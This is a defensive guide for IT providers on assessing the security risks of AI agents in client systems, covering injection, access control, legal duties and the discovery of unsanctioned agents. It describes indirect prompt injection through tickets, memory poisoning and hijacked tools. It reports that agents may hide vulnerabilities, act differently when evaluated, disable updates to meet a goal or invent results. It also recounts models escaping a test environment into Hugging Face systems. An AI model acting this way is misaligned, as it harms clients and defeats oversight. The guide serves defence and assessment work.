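# Assessing the Security Risks of AI Agents in Client IT Systems

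## What AI agents are and how they come to cause harm

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Given a customer's request, a chatbot writes text for a person to act on, while an agent can look up the customer's account, change a setting, send the reply and close the case. To do this work, agents are connected to a company's mail, files, code, cloud accounts and business applications, and an attacker or a mistake can affect much of the business through those connections. A provider, meaning an outside firm that manages or assesses a client organisation's IT or security, often has to judge that risk.

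In late 2026, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). They still do worse than people where the work calls for judgment. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Official figures covering all kinds of AI suggest shallower use. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI, and only a tenth of those used it extensively.

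### The parts of an agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as a model with memory and tools, working in an external environment. A security assessment also needs to cover the agent's instructions and credentials. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts both among the components that undermine the whole system if they are compromised.

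- The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces more text, including requests to use a tool.
- The instructions are the standing text in which a developer or the client sets out what the agent is for and what it must not do.
- Tools are functions the agent can call. Some only fetch information, such as a search or a database query. Others change something: they send mail, write files or run commands. A connector is software that links the agent to another application or data source.
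- Outside data is whatever the agent takes in while it works, such as tickets, web pages, documents and the replies of other programs.
- Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps, and in some products from earlier sessions.
- Credentials let the agent into other systems. Together with the account they belong to, they make up the agent identity. Many are access tokens, digital credentials that let their holder use a service without a password. If a support agent holds a token for the customer database, a thief who copies the token can query the same records.

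Dehghantanha describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its state, repeating until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused. The result of each call goes back to the model as more text, so an error in the second step can affect the eighth. The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions such as querying a database or sending an email. Dehghantanha recommends that defenders treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before the software acts on it.

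### One support ticket, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a small software company to say that it charged her twice in March and to ask for one payment back. Neither she nor the company intends any harm. The company's AI support agent can read tickets, look up accounts, issue refunds and send email.

A customer's support ticket triggers the agent. The software around the model combines the standing instructions, the ticket and any relevant notes in memory into a single block of text. An attacker can add text to this input without an account by writing to the support address. An employee with access to the configuration could change the instructions themselves. Even without an attacker, the instructions may be too vague. "Resolve billing complaints quickly", for example, doesn't specify whether a refund needs a second check.

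The model then plans to find the account, compare the charges, refund the duplicate and reply. The wording of a hostile ticket can change that plan. So can a tool's description, since agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government security agencies. Tampering with the model in advance would be worse, but Kim and colleagues regard attacks from inside the agent as less practical. Even without an attack, the model may misread a request for "one payment back" and cancel the customer's subscription.

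Next the agent looks up her account through a connector, using an access token. An attacker who has stolen the token can bypass the agent, and one who has compromised the connector can act through it. The six agencies describe how far this might go at a hypothetical support desk much like this one. The organisation there adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the agent checks permissions only at start-up and relies on that result afterwards. An attacker who takes over the component reaches account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even without an attacker, the lookup can return a different customer with the same name, and a token that gives access to every account will not prevent this.

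The model receives the records, the company's refund policy and the bank statement she attached. An attacker can supply false data at this step without giving the model any instructions, so a filter that looks for planted commands would not detect the attack. Kim and colleagues treat false data as a separate means of attack, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. A doctored bank statement would have the same effect here. Without an attacker, the likely mistake is that the model fills in missing information itself. If the policy document is missing, it may produce a plausible refund rule from its training. The agencies note that even agents with access to the right sources sometimes fall back on internal knowledge without marking it.

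Then the agent issues the refund and sends the reply. An earlier error can now cost money or leak data, because the refund goes to someone else's card or the reply contains another customer's details. The agent might also pay twice because the first call timed out and it tried again. An approval step, where a person must agree before the action takes effect, could catch some of these errors. Many companies do without one for at least part of their agents' work. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the trade publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed certain changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were building towards that within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and the 19-point fall is probably partly due to differences in who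 answered.

Last, the agent writes a note to memory. A note such as "this customer's refunds need no check" will affect how the agent handles later tickets. An attacker might plant such a note, but a muddled summary of a legitimate case could have the same effect.

### What separates an agent from ordinary automation

A conventional refund script might look for two equal charges in one month and return the second. Its developer wrote every branch, so an assessor can read the code and list what the script will do. Kim and colleagues contrast ordinary software, which largely follows a programmed workflow, with an agent, which can choose its workflow based on the task and the text it has taken in. For an agent, the only safe list of possible actions includes everything its tools and credentials permit, whether or not anyone intended it.

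In some agent products, the developer fixes the sequence of steps and the model only fills in each one. In others, the model picks both the steps and the tools. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale of workflow flexibility and on similar scales for six other properties, including memory, tools and the trustworthiness of the input. More flexibility generally means a larger attack surface, or more points at which an attacker could influence or enter the system. A provider learns little from hearing a client call a product an "agent" unless the provider also knows where the product sits on those scales.

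An agent also takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. With the right kind of query, a database can keep the two apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a web form ever runs as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. An agent can therefore follow a sentence in a customer's ticket as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

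Finally, an agent may respond to the same request with different actions on different days. The six agencies attribute this to randomness in the model's output, variation in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. An unchanged script that handled a case correctly on Monday will normally do so again on Tuesday, but one successful run by an agent doesn't show that the next will succeed. Headline capability figures also reflect this inconsistency. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's usual measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. That success rate is impressive in research but would be poor for a routine business task such as processing refunds.

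### Borrowed authority and ways to limit it

The central problem is that an AI agent can be a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into misusing its greater access. Security engineers used the term long before language models. For instance, a customer who cannot open the billing database writes a ticket that leads the support agent to mail her another customer's invoice. The six agencies describe a costlier case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments.

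Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so the risk remains and the client has to reduce its likelihood and impact. To estimate the impact, the assessor asks what would happen, at worst, if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. David C also cites a rule from a public discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the support desk's agent could not issue refunds while reading a stranger's mail, because the stranger has no power to issue them. A fixed check or an employee would have to release the money.

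Least privilege, the older and milder form of the same idea, means giving an account only the access its task requires. A support agent would hold a token that opens only the record of the customer who raised the ticket. The agencies give two examples of organisations granting too much access: a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

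Access limits will sometimes fail, and some tasks will require dangerous access. In either case, reversibility matters, meaning how fully and quickly someone can undo an action's effects. The company can take back a mistaken account credit in minutes, but it cannot take back a customer's home address emailed to a stranger. Both actions may look equally routine in the agent's plan, but a client that applies the same checks to both will check the credit too much or the email too little.

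### Three routes to harm

Attackers also use their own AI to break into systems, but that is a separate risk because it affects even clients who run no agents. The harms covered here come through an agent that the client runs, and they happen in three ways.

An outsider may misuse the client's agent, for example by writing the ticket or owning a web page that the agent will visit. Dehghantanha adds attackers who tamper with a package or plug-in before the client installs it, or who take over a service the agent relies on, such as a mail account. This group also includes thieves who use stolen tokens to act under the agent's identity. The client gave none of these people any authority, and the employee whose agent fetched the poisoned page may have done nothing wrong.

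An authorised user may also misuse the agent. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing in the system checks whether the person asking belongs to that group. The attack involves no planted document or stolen credential, so screening incoming content would not have stopped it.

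Outsiders and users are harder to tell apart when an agent is open to the public. Kim and colleagues group attackers by their access to the agent, so anyone who can type to it directly is a user-level adversary, even a stranger on a shop's website. For an assessment, it seems more useful to group them by the authority the client granted. The stranger is only allowed to ask questions about an order, and so counts as an outsider for anything else.

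The third route involves no hostile party. In the agencies' example, an agent whose goal is to maximise the time a system stays running turns off security updates because they cause restarts, which meets the goal as written. Vague requests and invented facts also lead to damage without anyone hostile being involved. Tools that look for an intruder have nothing to find in these cases, but tight permissions would still have helped in the example, because an agent without the right to change update settings cannot turn updates off.

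After an incident, it can be hard to tell which route led to the harm. In each case the log may show a legitimate agent identity doing something its permissions allowed, and in the agencies' procurement example this delays discovery. A refund to the wrong card might be theft by a stranger, fraud by an employee or a mix-up between two customers with the same name. To find out which, an investigator needs the text the agent received as well as a list of its actions.

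## Agreeing the scope of an assessment and who is responsible

Before a provider examines a client's AI agents, the two need to agree what the assessment covers and who is responsible for each agent. Suppose the support agent described earlier refunds the wrong card. The client wrote the agent's instructions, an AI company runs the model, and the provider manages its account and tokens. If nobody has written down who is responsible for what, each can plausibly blame the others, and more refunds may go out in the meantime.

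### What to put in writing

The agreement has to list the agents and systems covered, including each agent's connectors and credentials, because these determine what it can damage. For the support agent, the scope would include the ticket system, the customer database, the refund service, the mail account and the agent's memory. Few clients can supply a complete list at the start, and some will have unsanctioned agents, which run without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for IT. The agreement can authorise the provider to search for these in named parts of the client's systems. It should also specify whether the provider may switch off any it finds or only report them.

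The provider needs written authority to test, partly for legal reasons. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and getting an agent to open a file that the tester has no right to see could well count as unauthorised access. The client can only authorise tests on systems it controls. If the model runs on an AI company's servers and another firm runs the mail service, the provider has to check both companies' terms and get consent where the terms require it. The written authority should state the test dates and the accounts and data that testers may use, and name someone who can halt the work. Detailed safety rules belong in the test plan.

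Each agent then needs an owner, a named person at the client who accepts the risk of running it. For an agent that handles customer refunds, the head of customer support is usually a better owner than the IT department, because they know what a wrong refund costs and whether faster replies are worth the risk. IT issues the agent's accounts and should be responsible for its credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend setting out legal accountability and risk ownership in policy. Their advice is for developers, vendors and operators of agents. A provider that builds, sells and runs an agent is all three, so the agreement should state which of these roles the provider has for each agent.

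*Risk Considerations for Managed Service Provider Customers* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), suggests dividing the work through a shared responsibility model, which records in writing which tasks belong to the vendor, the customer or both. CISA had ordinary outsourcing in mind, with tasks such as applying patches and training staff. For agents, the list would also cover who edits the instructions, who approves a new connector, who revokes tokens and who keeps the text the agent received. A shared task still needs one named person, or each side may assume that the other has done it.

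The parties should also agree who may stop an agent. If the provider's night staff see the support agent sending invoices to strangers, they should be able to stop it without waiting for a director's approval. Stopping an agent can also leave customers unanswered and refunds half-finished, so a client may want to limit that power to certain agents or certain kinds of harm. The agreement has to define "stop", because closing a session may leave the agent's tokens valid and may not stop other agents it has created to handle parts of a task.

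### The five categories of risk in the joint guidance

The provider also needs a list of risks to look for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is a sensible starting point because six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US back it. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks for now, but their five categories of risk apply to any agent.

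Privilege risks come from excessive access and from misuse of an agent's identity. The agencies warn about keys and tokens that never change or that several agents share. A thief who steals a shared key gets the access of every agent that uses it, and the log may not show which agent acted. Tools that detect unusual behaviour can also miss a thief who uses a trusted identity.

Design and configuration risks arise from choices made during set-up. They include weak separation between agents, outdated lists of permitted actions, and two problems from the agencies' support-desk example: the unreviewed component and the permission check that ran only at start-up. An assessor can find many of these risks by reading the settings, without running the agent.

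Behaviour risks include an agent misreading a request, finding a harmful shortcut or following an attacker's instructions. The agencies also include deception. An agent may conceal a vulnerability it has found instead of reporting it, or act differently when it detects an evaluation, so a good test result may not carry over to daily work.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the agencies' example, a small coordination flaw makes several agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to each other until the traffic strains the system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which compromises a second agent and exposes sensitive data. An assessor who examined each agent separately could pass all of them and miss these risks.

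Accountability risks make it hard to establish what caused an action. The agencies describe a case in which several agents wrongly approve a payment, each making only a small part of the decision. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice was at fault. Even complete logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find, and some tools act outside the area that the client monitors. A contract that assigns losses by cause does little to settle who pays if the parties can't establish the cause.

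The five categories overlap. The agencies use the procurement agent as an example of a privilege risk, but other agents also trusted its output, which is a structural problem, and its logs were misleading, which is an accountability problem. It seems better to assess each agent under all five categories than to assign each finding to one category and count the totals.

### How the checklists compare

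The main alternative comes from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks specific to agents. OWASP released it in December 2025 as the 2026 edition, which was still the edition on its website in June 2026. The table matches the two lists approximately, since neither body designed its headings to fit the other's.

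| Category in the joint guidance | Nearest entries in OWASP's agentic list |
|---|---|
| Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Design and configuration | Unexpected code execution |
| Behaviour | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning; rogue agents |
| Structural | Tool misuse; supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure inter-agent communication; cascading failures |
| Accountability | No close match; human-agent trust exploitation comes nearest |

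OWASP's list is more specific about attacks. It has a separate entry for memory poisoning, which would cover a planted note about refunds. Another entry covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently, a problem the joint guidance hardly covers. However, a provider could work through all ten headings without recording that the client has no usable logs or that nobody owns the agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but their announcement gives named incidents for only six. Cascading failures and insecure communication between agents are among the four without one.

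MITRE ATLAS, kept by the US research nonprofit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tester can use it to describe an attack step by step in terms that other security teams recognise. Because it catalogues attacks, it offers little on damage without an attacker and nothing on ownership. The agencies also warned that ATLAS and OWASP's separate 2025 list for language models concentrate on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. MITRE had already begun adding techniques aimed at agents in late 2025, so a provider should check the current catalogue. The language-model list now has a 2026 edition, which puts more emphasis on agents, according to the security company Akamai.

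The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published mostly broader material. The agencies refer readers to its AI Risk Management Framework, for governing AI risks in general, and to its Zero Trust Architecture, which explains how to check each access request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. Both predate the wide business use of agents, and neither is a checklist of attacks on them. In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. These would be closer to what a provider needs, but anyone citing them to a client should first check which are final.

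For most assessments, the joint guidance seems the best basis for the first conversation with a client, because it covers ownership and records as well as attacks. OWASP's list is more useful once the provider is planning tests of a particular agent.

### The provider's own agents

Providers also use agents, for instance to sort security alerts, install patches or answer helpdesk tickets. These agents belong in the scope even if the client runs none itself. A provider's agent may hold credentials for dozens of clients. If access to each client's systems is poorly separated, an instruction hidden in one client's ticket could cause the agent to open another client's files.

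Attackers have exploited that position before. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) cites Operation Cloud Hopper, a large campaign against managed service providers, firms that run other organisations' IT under contract. The attackers compromised several providers and used the access clients had granted those providers to reach intellectual property and sensitive data belonging to clients around the world. The campaign did not involve AI agents, but a provider's agent now holds the same sort of access and also reads text from strangers.

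Security agents raise a further concern because they may have hacking skills. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on 24 July after an incident at OpenAI, which was using a benchmark to test how well a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, could carry out cyber attacks. To get the answers, the models went beyond their intended test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a product in ordinary use would do this. But a provider that uses an agent to probe a client's defences can't assume that the agent will stay within the agreed boundary just because its instructions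 describe one.

The directorate still expects agents to be a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, isolating agents from one another, and keeping a way to interrupt them. CISA's older advice on providers' accounts suits their agents well too. Clients should keep those accounts out of administrator groups, restrict them to the systems the provider manages, and disable them when not in use. CISA also tells clients to ask how a provider separates different customers' data. For an agent, the answer has to cover its memory and logs as well as its files.

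### When the provider also sells agents

A provider that sells agents gains if its assessment finds them safe, while one that sells agent security gains if it finds danger. These interests can affect the result even when the provider is honest, because it has to judge which agents to include, how hard to test them and how serious each finding is. After an incident, a provider that set up the agent's access also has an interest in blaming the model or the client's instructions.

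The provider should disclose in writing what it sells, what commission it earns and which of the client's agents it built or runs. It can also keep its findings separate from its product recommendations, so that the client can take the findings to another supplier. Disclosure doesn't remove the provider's incentive to skew its ratings, though, and a small client may be unable to tell whether a rating is fair.

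An independent reviewer can check whether the scope left out the provider's own products, repeat some of the tests and compare the ratings with the evidence. The reviewer can also examine the provider's internal agents under a confidentiality agreement, which avoids showing one client another's information. CISA suggests that an organisation without the expertise to assess outsourcing risks could hire an independent consultant, and the agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access.

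An outside reviewer can't reconstruct the text that the agent received if nobody kept it, and a reviewer that sells a competing product has its own conflict of interest. A client that can't afford a second full assessment could reasonably compromise by paying for outside review of only the agents that the provider sold or operates. The client should also keep its own evidence. CISA advises customers to maintain controls and logs separate from the vendor's, and to seek direct access to security logs and the right to examine the supporting systems on demand. Keeping this evidence costs less than a second opinion and stays useful after the assessment ends.

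### What the law requires of providers

In the EU, the main law is the NIS2 Directive (Directive 2022/2555), which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It generally covers medium and large providers of managed IT and managed security services. They must take proportionate security measures, including for their supply chains. After a significant incident, they must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 has no special rules for agents, but it defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an agent that deletes a client's records by mistake could trigger the duty to report even if no attacker was involved. National laws differ, and a provider established in the EU mainly answers to the country where it has its main establishment.

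The UK's equivalent was still not law at the start of December 2026. UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), shows that the Bill was introduced on 12 November 2025 and had its third reading in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026. The Commons considered House of Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

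The Bill would regulate medium and large managed service providers directly for the first time. The UK government defines a managed service as ongoing management of a customer's IT under a contract, by a firm that connects to the customer's systems or otherwise gains access to them. This would include monitoring a client's network or managing its firewall, but not selling software as a product or installing a system without managing it afterwards. A firm hired for a single assessment would probably also fall outside the definition, though the government gives no example of exactly that. Oddly, the Bill's duties might apply to a provider that runs an AI agent for a client but not to the company that sells the agent as a product.

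Providers within the definition would have to register with the Information Commission, take security measures proportionate to the risk and report significant incidents. According to Business Quarter, they would send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They would then have to identify and inform customers likely to have been harmed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that regulators could impose penalties based on turnover. Small providers would be exempt unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers.

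These duties will not apply immediately when the Bill becomes law. The UK government plans to bring them into force through secondary legislation, which will also set out the required security measures and the threshold for a reportable incident. Until then, a provider can't know exactly which agent failures it would have to report. However, the EU and UK versions of the GDPR already require a provider that processes personal data for a client to tell the client about a breach without undue delay.

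Ministers have also begun to address AI in the Bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised a specialist government capability to respond to major incidents involving agents. Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that a week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that what appears to be the same amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The amendment seems aimed more at the companies that make AI than at the providers that install it.

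### Contracts, insurance and who bears the loss

These laws mainly set duties towards regulators, and a client that has lost money usually still has to rely on its contract. The UK may change this. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the October budget promised a consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The government has not said whether it is considering a right to sue, new legal duties for vendors or both.

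In 2021, CISA told customers to get the provider's responsibilities during an incident, and any compensation for outages, in writing before signing. They should also agree to receive records of who used each account, for how long and what they did. The provider should disclose subcontractors that might expose the client's data to another party, and accept responsibility in writing for what they do. Agents complicate parts of this advice. If the support agent works under an employee's account, the record will name the employee. An AI company whose model reads the client's tickets probably counts as a subcontractor, although a provider may think of it as just a software supplier.

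The contract should also require faster warnings than the law does. Under the UK Bill, a provider could spend three days on its full report before it had to inform customers, and an agent can send many emails in that time. CISA recommends requiring providers to report suspected as well as confirmed incidents on their own systems.

Liability clauses need to cover losses that occur without a break-in. Suppose the provider gave the support agent access to every customer account, the client wrote a vague refund policy and the model misread a ticket. A clause that makes the provider pay for "security breaches" might not apply, because the agent used valid credentials and did what its permissions allowed. The parties could instead assign losses according to who controlled the failed safeguard. The provider would then bear losses caused by excessive access, and the client would bear losses caused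 by its instructions. Some losses will have both causes, so the contract also needs a rule for splitting the cost.

Insurance may have the same gap. A policy that pays only after unauthorised access might not cover a mistaken refund by an authorised agent, and a provider's professional liability policy might not cover work that an agent did without human review. Before the agent goes live, both parties should put these cases to their insurers in writing and ask whether their policies exclude losses caused by AI. The provider should also ask whether its policy limit applies to each client or to all claims together, because a fault in an agent that serves forty clients could lead to forty claims at once.

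## Finding a client's agents and tracing what they can reach

The provider usually has to build its own list of a client's AI agents, then work out which systems and data each one could affect. This matters most for unsanctioned agents, because nobody has checked what they can reach and nobody will remove their access when the employee who built them leaves.

### How common unknown agents are

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. It found that 82% of their organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells products for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

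The Alliance announced this result as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents. But the figure includes organisations that found one agent and shut it down the same day, and excludes those that have never searched, however many agents they have. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. The Alliance also sees a contradiction in the 68% who were highly confident that they could see their agents, but some of them may be confident because they search regularly and find unknown agents.

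Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data security company Rubrik, also reported high confidence among the 1,625 IT and security leaders surveyed for *The State of the Agent* (April 2026). Of these, 80% claimed strong or complete oversight of their agents, but only 23% claimed complete oversight. Rubrik considers even these figures too high.

IBM's annual breach study covers all unsanctioned AI, including chatbots. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Unsanctioned AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share. Because the sample includes only breached organisations, the figure can't show how common unsanctioned AI is elsewhere.

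Companies that sell security products produced or paid for all this research. It's enough to justify a search at every client, but not to predict how many agents a provider will find. The Alliance's results on location are more useful in practice. Unknown agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by developer-built workflows and business software with built-in automation (40% each). A search for installed products alone would miss many of these.

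### Where to look

Staff interviews are a good place to start, because only people can explain what an agent is for and who depends on it. Huntress' *AI Security Best Practices for MSPs*, a security vendor's checklist for managed service providers, suggests asking the owners of business applications about agents created inside them. Huntress would count any AI tool that can log in to a system, access data, call another program or trigger an action, but staff may think of theirs as a workflow or an assistant. It may work better to ask them which tasks they no longer do by hand.

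Some staff will keep quiet about their AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. More staff will probably answer honestly if the client promises not to punish them for it.

Purchase records such as invoices, expense claims and card statements show subscriptions to AI products and bills for model use, even if people aren't honest about them. ScrambleID's *Shadow AI Agents*, a vendor's guide, lists purchasing among five places to look. These records miss free tools and agents that a supplier adds to a product the client already pays for. Rubrik advises clients to find out which of their suppliers do this.

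The next source is the list of access grants in services such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. When an employee clicks "allow" to connect an AI assistant to a mailbox, the service usually records a grant under OAuth, a common standard for giving one application access to another without sharing a password. The grant shows which application has access and what it may read or change. It doesn't show whether the application is an agent, so somebody has to look up unfamiliar names. A meeting scheduler the client approved in 2023 may have since become an agent without needing a new grant.

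Agents also reach company data through managed platforms and tools on employees' devices, according to *AI agent discovery*, product documentation from the identity company Okta. An agent built inside the client's sales platform may not need an outside grant, so the assessor should check that platform's list of agents and automations. The list of grants also won't show an agent that uses a copied key or works in a browser where the employee has already logged in.

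Service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, can reveal agents that run on servers. An assessor can search for accounts without a named owner, accounts created in the past year, and keys that never expire. Code repositories and the systems that build and release software often have their own machine accounts, which the main company directory may not list.

Many agents don't have their own accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. In both cases, the logs record the agent's actions under the same name as other activity.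 The pattern of use may still reveal the agent, for example if an accountant's account reads 3,000 files at four in the morning.

Software inventories of laptops and servers find coding agents, desktop assistants, browser extensions and programs that run a model locally. The assessor should also look for configuration files, especially those for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. These files list an agent's connectors even when the agent isn't running. Inventories miss most home-made agents. A script of a few dozen lines that calls a model and runs commands has no installer, so the inventory shows only Python or the other general-purpose software that runs it.

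Network records can reveal some of these scripts, because most have to contact a model provider. Web proxies and similar tools compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue covers more than 31,000 applications, but as Canale and Soulis point out, Microsoft's product can't discover anything outside it. Network records also don't show which program made a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same model. Laptops away from the office network may not appear in the records, and models that run on the laptop itself won't.

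The client's own accounts with model companies typically list each API key and how much it has been used, which helps to find agents running in the cloud as well as on laptops. They won't show an employee's personal key.

One agent may turn up as an invoice, an access grant and a program on a laptop, so the assessor has to merge the results, ideally by matching accounts and keys. The assessor should first follow up any activity that no interview or invoice explains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. A client with a half-finished registry should probably wait before denying access, because doing so could cut off agents that the business relies on.

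### A test of detecting agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis tried to detect the home-made agents that inventories miss. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, scans a Windows computer every hour. It checks running programs and their connections, as well as settings, installed software and Windows' records of what has run. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites. It doesn't read prompts or conversations, or block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge.

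The program flags a home-made script as a probable agent if the script is in contact with a model and has also started a command shell, which is a program that runs text commands. Connections and shells alone are poor evidence, because ordinary developer work, such as installing a software package, also involves downloading data and running commands. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves exactly like an agent but connects to a service without AI. A detector can't distinguish the twin from an agent unless it checks which service the program connects to.

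They tested this on one laptop with 12 imitation agents and nine harmless tasks, three of which were behavioural twins. They ran the whole set five times, and an agent or task counts as flagged in the table if the detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detection method | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
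| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The list of names matched nothing because none of the imitation agents used a known product's name. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would work at a client. Canale and Soulis corrected the program after earlier runs exposed a false alarm and several missed agents, then retested it on the same cases. Two of the 12 agents showed up in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, the program found 11 of the 12. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%, which overlaps with the intervals for both behavioural rules.

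Timing is a bigger problem. In the main test, the scans began within seconds of each agent starting, while in normal use an agent might run for most of an hour before the next scan. Canale and Soulis also ran 40 scans at random times on an agent that connected only intermittently, and 15 of them found it. Some model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can recognise these services only while Windows has the service's name stored. When an agent kept one connection open to such a service, the program lost track of the agent within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss it.

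The program never found agents that ran for only five seconds, ran inside a Linux system on the same laptop, or reached their model through an unlisted intermediary, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a laptop has no agents. A positive result is more useful because it identifies the program and user and gives the reason for the alert. Continuous logging should catch more short-lived agents, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

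Scanning laptops is also a way of monitoring staff. Canale and Soulis advise organisations covered by the GDPR to assume they need a data protection impact assessment. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring. The client should settle these points before the provider installs anything.

### Will unsanctioned agents multiply?

Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make unapproved software grow exponentially. Their laptop tests provide no evidence either way. The argument is that agents leave behind scripts, automations and connectors that nobody approved, and that some of these are agentic themselves and can create more. They model the number of such items as follows:

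X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved items in month t, and δ is the share that the organisation removes or people abandon each month. φ is the share of items that can create new ones, and each item in that share creates σ a month. A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ items a month.

If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents. For example, if a tenth of the items can create others and each of those creates one a month, more than 10% of all the items must disappear every month to stop the total from growing without limit.

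Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, but a real company would run into limits on budgets, attention and useful tasks. A provider shouldn't present this growth to a client as a forecast.

The model does illustrate why it matters to retire old agents, which many organisations fail to do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the survey of 418 professionals, found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and just 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

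### What to record about each agent

Each agent that the search turns up needs a record. The table shows what one might contain for the support agent described earlier.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
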